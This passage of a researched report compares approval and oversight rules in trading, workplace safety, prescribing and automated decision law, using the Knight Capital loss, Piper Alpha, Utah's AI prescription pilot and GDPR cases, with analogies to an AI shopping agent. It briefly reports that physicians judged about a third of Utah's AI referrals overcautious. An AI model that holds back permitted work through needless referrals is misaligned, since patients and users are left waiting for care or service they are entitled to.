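In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading system, or that let customers do so. It requires controls at the point where orders enter the market, whether a person or a program created them. Unlike the EU regulation, it doesn't require a named person to approve each algorithm.

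The broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold, exceed appropriate limits on price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control over its financial limits, so a customer's trading software can't raise its own limits. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

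A limit offers little protection if it is easy to change. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists among firms' failings a lack of adequate procedures for changing thresholds during the day, including changes made without approval and temporary increases with no mechanism to reverse them. If a temporary increase is never reversed, an approval given for one afternoon covers every later order. FINRA also considers it good practice for staff to record why they released an order from a soft block, and for a supervisor to review those reasons separately.

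### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a software update went wrong. The fullest account used here is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

The update was for Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for retail investors that morning, and Knight had written new code to take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never removed. To start the new code, Knight reused the marker that had once switched on Power Peg.

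Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold, and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the router, and didn't test whether Power Peg would still stop. The program remained on Knight's servers and could still place orders, but it would no longer stop once the customer's order was filled.

Knight installed the new code in stages, starting on 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

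At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, the mistake began to produce error messages. Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them before trading began.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders even after it had filled the customer's request. Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions, roughly 1,500 a second, covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

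While this happened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Its monitoring screen didn't show the limit, produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because those servers began running Power Peg as well.

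Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the company's earlier loss.

A reviewer could have read every line of the new code without finding the fault, because one server was running different code. To approve software safely, a company has to check that the approved version is the one running. The SEC considered that a simple double-check could have found the missed server. Software could also do this check by comparing a digest of the code on each server with a digest of the approved version, like the digest of the quiz questions in the UT Austin slides. However, the SEC's order doesn't describe any formal approval of the update, so Knight is better evidence of what happens without a proper release procedure than of how a careful one fails.

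Enforced limits would have helped even if nobody had understood the fault. If the unwanted positions had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million in about one second. A person watching a screen can't react that quickly, which is a good reason not to rely on monitoring alone.

The same order also describes people signing certifications without noticing what they said. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate, which was supposed to state that the firm's controls complied with the rule but stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC found that this was an unintentional drafting error and that the chief executive had not noticed it. Eight senior employees had signed certifications with a similar mistake in an earlier report. This is only one company, but all nine people had a strong professional reason to read what they signed.

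### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

One objection to using these rules as a model for AI agents is that a trading firm decides how its algorithm will work before approving it, whereas an agent may choose its method after approval. Ana's agent might go to a website that nobody tested it on, write a short program or hand part of the job to another agent. She can therefore learn less about what it will do by testing it in advance.

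The trading rules also tie retesting to changes that somebody at the firm makes, which is the wrong trigger for AI agents. ESMA suggests that a firm should consider retesting an algorithm before using it for new securities or on new trading venues. But an agent can move from Grocer A to Grocer B on its own in the middle of a task, with no change to its software.

But this difference is easy to exaggerate, because trading algorithms respond to market data that nobody can predict, so the person who authorises one never knows which orders it will place. ESMA also reports that some traders now use neural networks, reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce signals, which more traditional software then acts on, often with no human intervention. It wants firms to consider the full range of possible signals when they set their limits, including signals from systems that may give different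 answers to the same input. The software that acts on these signals can still do only a few things, such as placing and cancelling orders, whereas an agent with a web browser can do far more.

The best reply to the objection is that limits on outcomes work for both. A maximum order value stops an excessive order whether it came from a simple formula, a neural network or a human trader. Suppose Ana's bank allowed her agent to pay only Grocer A, at most €70 per order and no more than once a week. The bank could enforce these limits without knowing how the agent reached its decisions. The repeat of the €60 order would have to wait until the following week, and the order that rose to €66 would go through. The bank would block the €20 order from Grocer B, but Ana could release that one order without adding the shop to her list.

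For one approval to cover an agent's later decisions, somebody other than the agent has to enforce the limits. The SEC's requirement of exclusive control has the same purpose. The spending limits in the EU's draft payment regulation would let a customer's bank enforce limits, since it can count euros, payees and payments, and every card payment has to pass through it.

Many other agent actions are harder to limit than purchases. Sending an e-mail, giving a restaurant the user's address or deleting a file has no price, and no single company sees all of these actions before they happen. A developer could still block some of them completely or require fresh approval for each one, but it's hard to write a numerical limit that allows ordinary e-mails and stops embarrassing ones. Limits on outcomes therefore work well for purchases but much less well for an agent that runs someone's inbox.

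Even for purchases, limits only cap the damage. An agent could spend €70 on the wrong food every week without breaking any of Ana's three rules. A trading firm has staff on duty who might notice such a pattern, and it has capital to absorb the loss. Ana is asleep, so her limits should be tight enough that she could accept the worst result they allow.

Software updates are a further difficulty. A trading firm stays fully responsible for software it buys from others, and it must have enough knowledge and documentation to meet that responsibility. Ana has neither, and if the agent's developer replaces the underlying model overnight, different software will be acting under her existing mandate. The trading rules would require a designated person to authorise a substantial update before it went live. A developer could likewise suspend every mandate after such an update until the user reconfirms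 it, but if updates were frequent, users would soon be confirming without reading.

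## Work permits, prescriptions and device changes

Safety rules often tie an approval to one job, such as work in a storage tank, or to one prescription, because a death cannot be reversed. In finance, a bank can refund an unauthorised payment and a trading firm can absorb some losses. But American regulators approve some changes to medical software in advance, and Utah is testing whether an AI system can renew prescriptions by itself once doctors have checked its early decisions.

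### Permits for confined spaces

Workers who climb into a tank, a sewer or a silo may face toxic gas, too little oxygen, or loose material that can bury them. An Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule, 29 CFR 1910.146, requires a written permit for such entries in American general industry, which excludes construction, farming and shipyards. An entry supervisor signs the permit before anyone goes in. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) defines "entry" to include the work that follows inside, so one signature covers the whole job.

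The permit must record:

- the space, the purpose of the entry, the date and how long the permit lasts
- who may enter, who watches from outside and who supervises
- the hazards, and how the crew has controlled them (for example, by locking a valve or ventilating the tank)
- the acceptable entry conditions, which the University of Maryland's *OSHA Permit-Required Confined Spaces Standard (29 CFR 1910.146)* defines as those that must exist for workers to enter and work safely
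- the results of the first and later tests, who ran them and when
- the rescue services, the means of communication and the equipment
- any other permits for work in the same space, such as a welding permit

The rule sets no fixed number of hours. OSHAcademy, a training provider, explains that the permit can't last longer than the named task takes. The reason is fairly clear from the list. A gas test measures the air only at the time of the test, and the precautions suit one kind of work. If a crew with a permit to inspect a tank for rust starts welding, the welding creates fumes that nobody planned for. If the permit ran until the end of the month, a crew could enter relying on a gas test from three weeks earlier.

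The supervisor must cancel the permit when the work is finished, or when a condition that the permit doesn't allow arises in or near the space. Such a condition can arise even if the crew changes nothing. For example, a lorry idling beside the opening could fill the tank with exhaust.

The permit also largely defines in advance what counts as a material change. OSHA treats air with less than 19.5 per cent oxygen as hazardous, so a fall from 20.9 to 20.5 per cent would normally leave the permit valid, while a fall to 19 per cent would end it. Trading firms have no comparable threshold for software updates. OSHA's parallel rule for construction sites also lets the supervisor suspend a permit when the problem is temporary and creates no new hazard, but the supervisor must then fully reassess the space before anyone goes back in.

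Even with a signed permit, an attendant stays outside throughout the work and must order the workers out if a prohibited condition appears.

### Piper Alpha

Two work permits can each be valid but dangerous in combination. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire at Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published his findings in *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990).

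The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. On the day of the accident, pump A was out of service under a maintenance permit. A contractor's crew had a separate permit to remove the pump's pressure safety valve for testing. The crew hadn't put the valve back when the day shift ended, so they closed the opening with a metal plate and suspended their permit until the next day.

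At about 9.45 p.m. pump B stopped and wouldn't restart. The night shift knew about the maintenance permit for pump A and that the main overhaul hadn't begun, so they thought they could bring pump A back into use. They didn't know that the valve was missing. Cullen concluded that when they tried to restart pump A, condensate leaked from the plate, which wasn't tight. The first explosion came at about 10 p.m.

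Cullen traced the night shift's ignorance to the handover, where nobody mentioned that the valve had been removed, and to the platform's permit system. The written procedure didn't require staff to cross-reference permits when one job affected another, and staff kept suspended permits in a different office from the control room. Cullen also found that staff regularly departed from the procedure. Several people who had handled the permits were dead, so he had to reconstruct parts of the evening from other evidence.

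The night shift's reading of the maintenance permit was reasonable but incomplete, because whether they could safely restart the pump depended on a job described on another piece of paper. An AI agent could make the same kind of mistake if it checked only its own mandate. For example, Ana might give one agent a standing approval to buy weekly groceries and ask another to book her a fortnight abroad. If the first agent didn't check for the trip, it would have food delivered while she was away.

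OSHA addresses part of this problem by requiring each permit to list other permits for the same space. Whenever responsibility passes to someone else, the supervisor must also check that the work still matches the permit. Cullen also recommended putting locks and tags on the valves that isolate equipment under repair, where a worker would find them even without knowing about the other permit.

### Signing prescriptions for controlled drugs

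American doctors who electronically prescribe controlled drugs, such as opioid painkillers, must follow the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) rules in 21 CFR Part 1311. The prescribing software shows the doctor the date, the patient's name, the drug, its strength and form, the quantity, the directions and any refills, and her own name, address and DEA number. She then marks the prescription as ready to sign.

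While those details are still on the screen, the software prompts her to authenticate with two factors. She can choose from the same three kinds as a European payer: knowledge, possession and biometrics. If she uses a physical token, LegalFix's *Additional requirements for two-factor authentication* requires it to be separate from the computer she is signing in to. Completing the authentication is her legal signature, and the software can't send the prescription without it. The software then digitally signs and archives the prescription.

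If anyone changes the details after a doctor has marked a prescription as ready, the federal regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition, require another review and marking. Changing 20 tablets to 30 is enough to trigger this, as is changing the drug. Dynamic linking, by contrast, protects only a payment's amount and payee.

Under the rule in CustomsMobile's *Requirements for signing a controlled substance prescription*, a prescriber can sign several prescriptions for a patient with one authentication, but must first mark each one as ready while the software displays its details. For example, a surgeon prescribing an opioid painkiller and a sedative would mark each separately, then authenticate once to sign both.

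This saves her a step, but it isn't a standing approval, because her signature covers only the two prescriptions that already exist and that she can see. If she adds a third drug that afternoon, she has to mark and sign it separately. The list can also cover only one patient, so she can't clear a whole day's queue with one fingerprint, the way insurers' doctors have allegedly signed claim denials in bulk.

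The prescription itself can be a standing approval, though. Federal rules let doctors authorise up to five refills within six months for many controlled drugs, but none for the most tightly restricted group. A pharmacist can therefore supply a refill in March under a prescription signed in January. The screen shows the number of refills, so the doctor approves that number along with the first supply.

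A nurse may enter the prescription information for the doctor. According to CustomsMobile, the doctor is still responsible if the prescription she signs doesn't conform to the law. She may not lend anyone her token or password. The same arrangement would suit an AI agent, which could fill in every field and leave the signing to her. But the rule can't ensure that she reads the fields, and a tired doctor could mark both prescriptions as ready after a glance.

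### Authorising changes to a device in advance

Medical device manufacturers in the United States normally need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a significant change before they release it. This works poorly for AI software, which developers may want to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes the manufacturer intends to make later. A change that follows the plan needs no new submission.

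The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), non-binding guidance on AI software, divides a manufacturer's plan into a description of the specific changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how one change might affect another. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests and their pass marks, and how the manufacturer will release the update and inform users.

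For example, a company whose program helps doctors spot skin cancer in photographs from one camera model might plan to add two more models. Its protocol might require 2,000 new photographs from each, and specify the share of cancers the updated program must find and the number of false alarms it may raise. The company can release the update under the plan, without going back to the FDA, only if it passes. A version for patients to use at home would fall outside the plan and would probably need a new submission.

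The plan is a standing approval for a class of changes, unlike the EU's trading rules, which require a person to authorise each substantial update to an algorithm. The FDA can skip authorising each update because it has already seen the test the update must pass. The law also requires the original device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes.

A similar arrangement could help when a developer replaces an agent's model overnight. An independent body could approve a class of updates and a test for them, so that users would have to reconfirm their mandates only after an update outside that class. The test would be difficult to design. A skin cancer program does one task, and testers can measure its accuracy on photographs with known diagnoses, but nobody has an equivalent set of cases for everything a general-purpose agent might do with an inbox and a credit card.

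The law and the guidance also do not show how well devices perform after several rounds of planned changes. Finding out would require data from patients.

### Utah's prescription renewals

A change control plan covers changes to software, but doesn't remove doctors from the decisions the software supports. Utah's pilot with Doctronic, a telehealth company, could eventually remove them from some decisions. Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It isn't allowed to start a new treatment or change a dose. State and federal law would otherwise bar an AI from handling prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived those rules and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

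The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries. It excludes controlled drugs, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the renewal procedure. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The system compares the label with prescription records in the Surescripts network and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can send a renewal back to a physician.

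The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah approved a similar arrangement in October 2026 for Nolla Health, whose AI chooses and prescribes acne creams and gels.

| Physician's review | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
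| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| A monthly sample | 5–10 per cent | At least 10 per cent |

A human is in the loop only in the first phase. In the second phase, a doctor may discover a mistake after the patient has taken the tablets.

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives a different threshold for Doctronic, under which doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The list has at least nine classes, so this would mean at least 2,250 reviews. Under the agreement's wording, the 250 patients would be spread over 190 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug. If each patient had one renewal, a dangerous error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals would have about a 78 per cent chance of not appearing among those 250.

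The agreement also sets no minimum score for starting the second phase, though Doctronic must report how often its system and the physicians agree. Doctronic plans regular updates, and the agreement doesn't return the system to the first phase after an update. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites Stanford professor Michelle Mello on a related risk she calls "scope creep": once people have accepted an AI tool, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received. The FDA's plans are stricter about both minimum scores and updates. Utah can, however, end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

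The published results cover five months. According to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28 per cent of cases to a physician, who considered 31 per cent of those referrals overcautious.

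In six or seven of every 100 requests, therefore, the AI would have renewed a prescription that a doctor wanted to look into further. In the second phase, such renewals would go straight to the pharmacy, though they weren't necessarily dangerous. In an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements up to that point as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

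These figures are weak support for letting the system run alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample is small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has since started an independent review. The physicians also judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a problem it never asked about. Most importantly, the pilot was still in its first phase when the results came out in May 2026, so they cover interactive approvals by doctors and provide no direct evidence about unattended renewals.

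In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), dated 21 April. The board argued that a renewal requires a fresh assessment of the patient, because doses may need adjusting and side effects or interactions may have appeared. If this is right, each renewal is a new decision that the original prescription can't cover.

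The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies that ordinary renewals often involve little assessment. In a May 2026 memorandum, it cites clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests, and pharmacists who may give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. This is a fair point about the standard the AI has to meet. But the office concedes that a patient's full history matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

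The memorandum also shows how hard it is to define a safe class of drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For apixaban, a blood thinner, it proposed asking about bleeding before every refill, keeping current laboratory results on file and requiring a visit to a physician at about 90 days. Yet the list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. HealthDay reports that the state kept the programme and dropped two drugs.

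After Doctronic's review before dispatch ends, a renewal can still carry a doctor's name. The agreement protects physicians from certain state enforcement for merely being the named prescriber of an AI-issued renewal. Nolla's prescriptions will also carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them. Naming a clinician in this way is close to the "human-approved" label that Gervais objects to. By contrast, the DEA's rules for controlled drugs allow only the practitioner named on the prescription to sign it.

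Doctronic's agreement was signed in October 2025 and lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, so it could continue past October 2026 only with the extension. Utah has set tighter terms for a second renewal pilot, which is run by August AI and initially covers about 148 drugs. HealthDay reports that August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. That seems better than reducing oversight after a fixed number of patients, because someone has to look at the results and decide.

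### When safety rules allow approval in advance

The change control plans and the Utah pilot both define what they cover clearly enough for an outsider to check whether a camera model is in the plan or a drug is on Utah's list. "Routine" renewals would be too vague, as is "handle my shopping". The trouble with flecainide and apixaban suggests that even experts who name every item may need several attempts to get the list right.

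Testing comes before unattended work, and a few good results prove little. Suppose Ana watches her agent place ten grocery orders without a mistake and then lets it shop alone. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, ten clean orders are compatible with an error rate as high as 26 per cent. That may be tolerable for groceries, where limits on each order cap the loss. For medicines, even 250 clean cases would be compatible with an error rate of about 1.2 per cent, and one of those errors could be fatal. The number of supervised runs should therefore depend on how bad an error could be.

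Advance approval also limits what the system may do and specifies which events send the decision back to a person. Utah's system can't change a dose, and it must refer a patient whose records conflict. These triggers work only for problems that the system can detect. An oxygen meter only has to measure the air in the tank, but Doctronic's AI has to recognise that a patient's answer is worrying before it can refer the case. If the same model makes the decision and determines when to refer it, a single misunderstanding can cause both a wrong decision and a failure to refer it.

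This scheme is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent. Its developer could write a list of permitted actions, but a list short enough to test would exclude much of what makes a general agent useful. None of these rules specifies how to make that trade-off. They come from settings with a trained supervisor, a manufacturer or a state office that can withdraw permission, and Ana has none of these.

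Returning a decision to a person also requires someone to be available and a safe way to wait for them. Workers can wait outside a tank, and if Ana's agent finds an unexpected price overnight, it can hold the order until morning. A patient who has run out of heart medicine can't always wait for a doctor, which is part of Utah's case for automating renewals.

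## Human sign-off on automated decisions about people

In Utah, an AI system can renew a prescription in the name of a doctor who never saw the request. Companies that use software to refuse loans or dismiss workers also have a reason to put a person's name on the decision, because several laws restrict decisions that no person made. Courts and regulators have therefore had to decide how much a person must do for a decision to count as that person's own.

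The people who sign these decisions don't bear the consequences, whereas Ana pays for any mistake herself if she approves a grocery order without reading it. A bank employee who approves a loan refusal without reading it leaves the applicant without a loan.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit as examples of legal effects. The GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention as examples of decisions that Article 22 covers.

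Software may still decide alone in three situations, which GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights
- the person has given explicit consent

If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

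A human can therefore get involved before or after the decision. If someone takes a real part beforehand, Article 22 doesn't apply. If the software decides alone under the contract or consent exception, a human gets involved only when the affected person asks afterwards, so this safeguard, like the refund right for card payments, helps only people who complain.

### What a reviewer has to do

An organization can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click to approve a decision, according to guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities, revised in February 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

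The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, endorsed these guidelines. They don't bind courts, but they show what regulators are likely to look for. In draft guidance of March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority similarly wanted reviewers to have real power to overrule the software, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026).

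Suppose a lender's software recommends refusing 200 applications a day, and one employee has to confirm each refusal. In an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes per application. More time wouldn't help if her screen showed only a score, because she would have nothing to check it against. Seeing the applicant's payslips would let her check the score, but she still couldn't overrule it herself if she needed her manager's permission.

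The rate at which a reviewer overrules the software is hard for an outsider to interpret. If she confirms 10,000 recommendations in a row, she may be clicking without reading, or the software may be very good. Regulators could treat the rate as a reason to investigate, and experiments with planted errors can show which explanation is right.

### When the score is the decision

Two companies can also split a decision, so that one calculates a score and the other acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement in its SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023.

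SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score for the probability that a person will repay her debts and sells it to banks and other businesses. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that only its customers made decisions about people.

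The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan. The Court was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant would have to seek an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA, which did know, would not have to explain it to her.

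The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if the person never objects. It left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring. It didn't specify how much a bank must rely on a score to meet the "draws strongly" test, so there will be disputes about lenders that combine a score with other evidence.

According to Rijo, the Court said in a later case, C-203/22, that companies must explain to the affected person the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims this would reveal a trade secret must take the claim to the authority or court rather than refuse to answer.

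The SCHUFA ruling doesn't concern AI agents, but it suggests a useful test for them. Suppose an agent reads 40 job applications, recommends one candidate and asks a manager to confirm. If she sees only that candidate's name and a short summary, the agent has in effect rejected the other 39. Her approval is recent and specific, but the agent made most of the decision.

### Uber and Ola drivers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It argued that employees on a specialist risk team had reviewed the software's findings, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

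The appeal court disagreed. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and the court concluded that their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic. So a company that relies on human review needs evidence of what its reviewers did. In the Ola case and a second Uber case, the court also ordered the companies to tell drivers more about their automated systems, including Uber's system for matching drivers with passengers and Ola's system for giving drivers a fraud probability score.

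In a separate Dutch case, Uber received a much larger penalty. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, complaints by 171 French drivers led the Dutch authority to investigate deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these automated decisions. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, dates the decision to 17 August 2026 and calls the fine the second-largest under the GDPR.

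In the 2023 case, employees had at least looked at the software's results. In its statement *Automated decisions* (2026), the French data protection authority, CNIL, attributes the 2026 finding to a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet made a final decision. The company denies ever automating permanent deactivations, according to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report. It also considers the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers across Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers suspended over suspected fraud, who also lost income while suspended.

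### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the article's general ban. The campaign group EDRi (2026) made a similar objection.

The member states resisted the change. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April, the compromise text keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions. But it adds to the preamble that, under the contract exception, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

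The new explanation could matter a lot to lenders. On a strict reading, a bank never needs software to decide alone, because it can always hire people to read loan applications. The explanation would remove that objection to a bank using the exception. The ban would stay in place, but more companies could qualify for the exception.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. A summary in Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions no change to Article 22. Talks with the European Parliament will start only once it has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 therefore still applies as the EU adopted it in 2016.

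### The United Kingdom and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decision-making technology, and the main duties for businesses start on 1 January 2027.

| | May software make a significant decision alone? | What counts as human involvement | What the person can do |
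|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No, with three exceptions | Review by someone with authority and competence who considers the relevant data (regulators' guidelines) | Obtain human intervention and contest the decision, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| UK | Yes, with safeguards, but tighter limits apply to sensitive data | "Meaningful" involvement in taking the decision | Obtain human intervention, make representations and contest the decision |
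| California | Yes, after notice | Review by someone who understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | Opt out, with exceptions, and ask how the business used the technology |

The UK law doesn't fully define "meaningful". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, an unofficial copy of the text, includes a duty to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means using software to evaluate personal characteristics, such as whether someone is likely to repay a loan. Article 22D also lets a minister specify by regulation when human involvement is or isn't meaningful. A future government could therefore accept a light form of sign-off or rule it out.

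California's rules themselves include a more detailed test. They don't apply to a business that uses software to choose tenants if an employee meets all the conditions in the table. If the employee doesn't know what the software's score means, the business has to give applicants notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision.

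The regulations apply to significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They could cover an agent that a landlord uses to turn down Ana's application for a flat, but they don't cover one that picks her olive oil.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also regulates some of the same decisions. Its list of high-risk AI systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness, filter job applications or evaluate workers. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

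Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. One person could supervise a system that makes thousands of recommendations if she can step in, as a trader does with an algorithm. The GDPR might still require closer human involvement in an individual decision.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as cameras that compare faces in a railway station with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who she claims to be, like the fingerprint prompt in Ana's banking app.

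A second person helps only if she forms her own view. Suppose each reviewer misses one false match in five. Together they will miss only one in 25 if their mistakes are independent, but still one in five if the second copies the first. According to the Act's preamble, it could be enough for the system to log the separate checks automatically. But no one can tell from such a log whether the second person looked at the faces before seeing the first person's answer.

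The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of these systems, so the strictest rule could apply to few of the matches that lead to an arrest.

These duties haven't started yet. On 29 June 2026, the EU delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and remote biometric identification. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the agreement behind the new dates.

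### Foreclosure affidavits

In many American states, a lender must go to court before taking a borrower's home. It usually supports its case with an affidavit, a sworn statement that the borrower has missed payments and owes a certain sum. The signer swears to personal knowledge of the facts, which normally means having checked the lender's records.

In 2010, lawyers for homeowners showed that some signers hadn't done this. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. In a month of 22 eight-hour days, that leaves about one minute for each. He also testified that he didn't check most of what the affidavits said and didn't sign them in front of a notary, although the documents stated that he had. The press called the practice "robo-signing".

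That September, GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states, and other large lenders soon paused foreclosures. In February 2012, the federal government and 49 states announced a settlement worth about $25 billion with the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures. About $1.5 billion of it was for borrowers who had lost their homes. The settlement also covered other misconduct, such as mishandling requests for lower payments, so the total doesn't measure the harm from unread affidavits alone.

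The lenders described the affidavits as a paperwork problem. This is partly fair, since many of the borrowers had missed payments and an unread affidavit can still be true. But the court relied on the signer to check the file and catch errors, such as payments the bank had recorded under the wrong account.

The settlement required signers to base affidavits on their own review of reliable records. It also barred servicers from paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste. The pay rule may be more useful than the review rule, because signers had already been swearing that they knew the facts.

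### Cigna's batch denials

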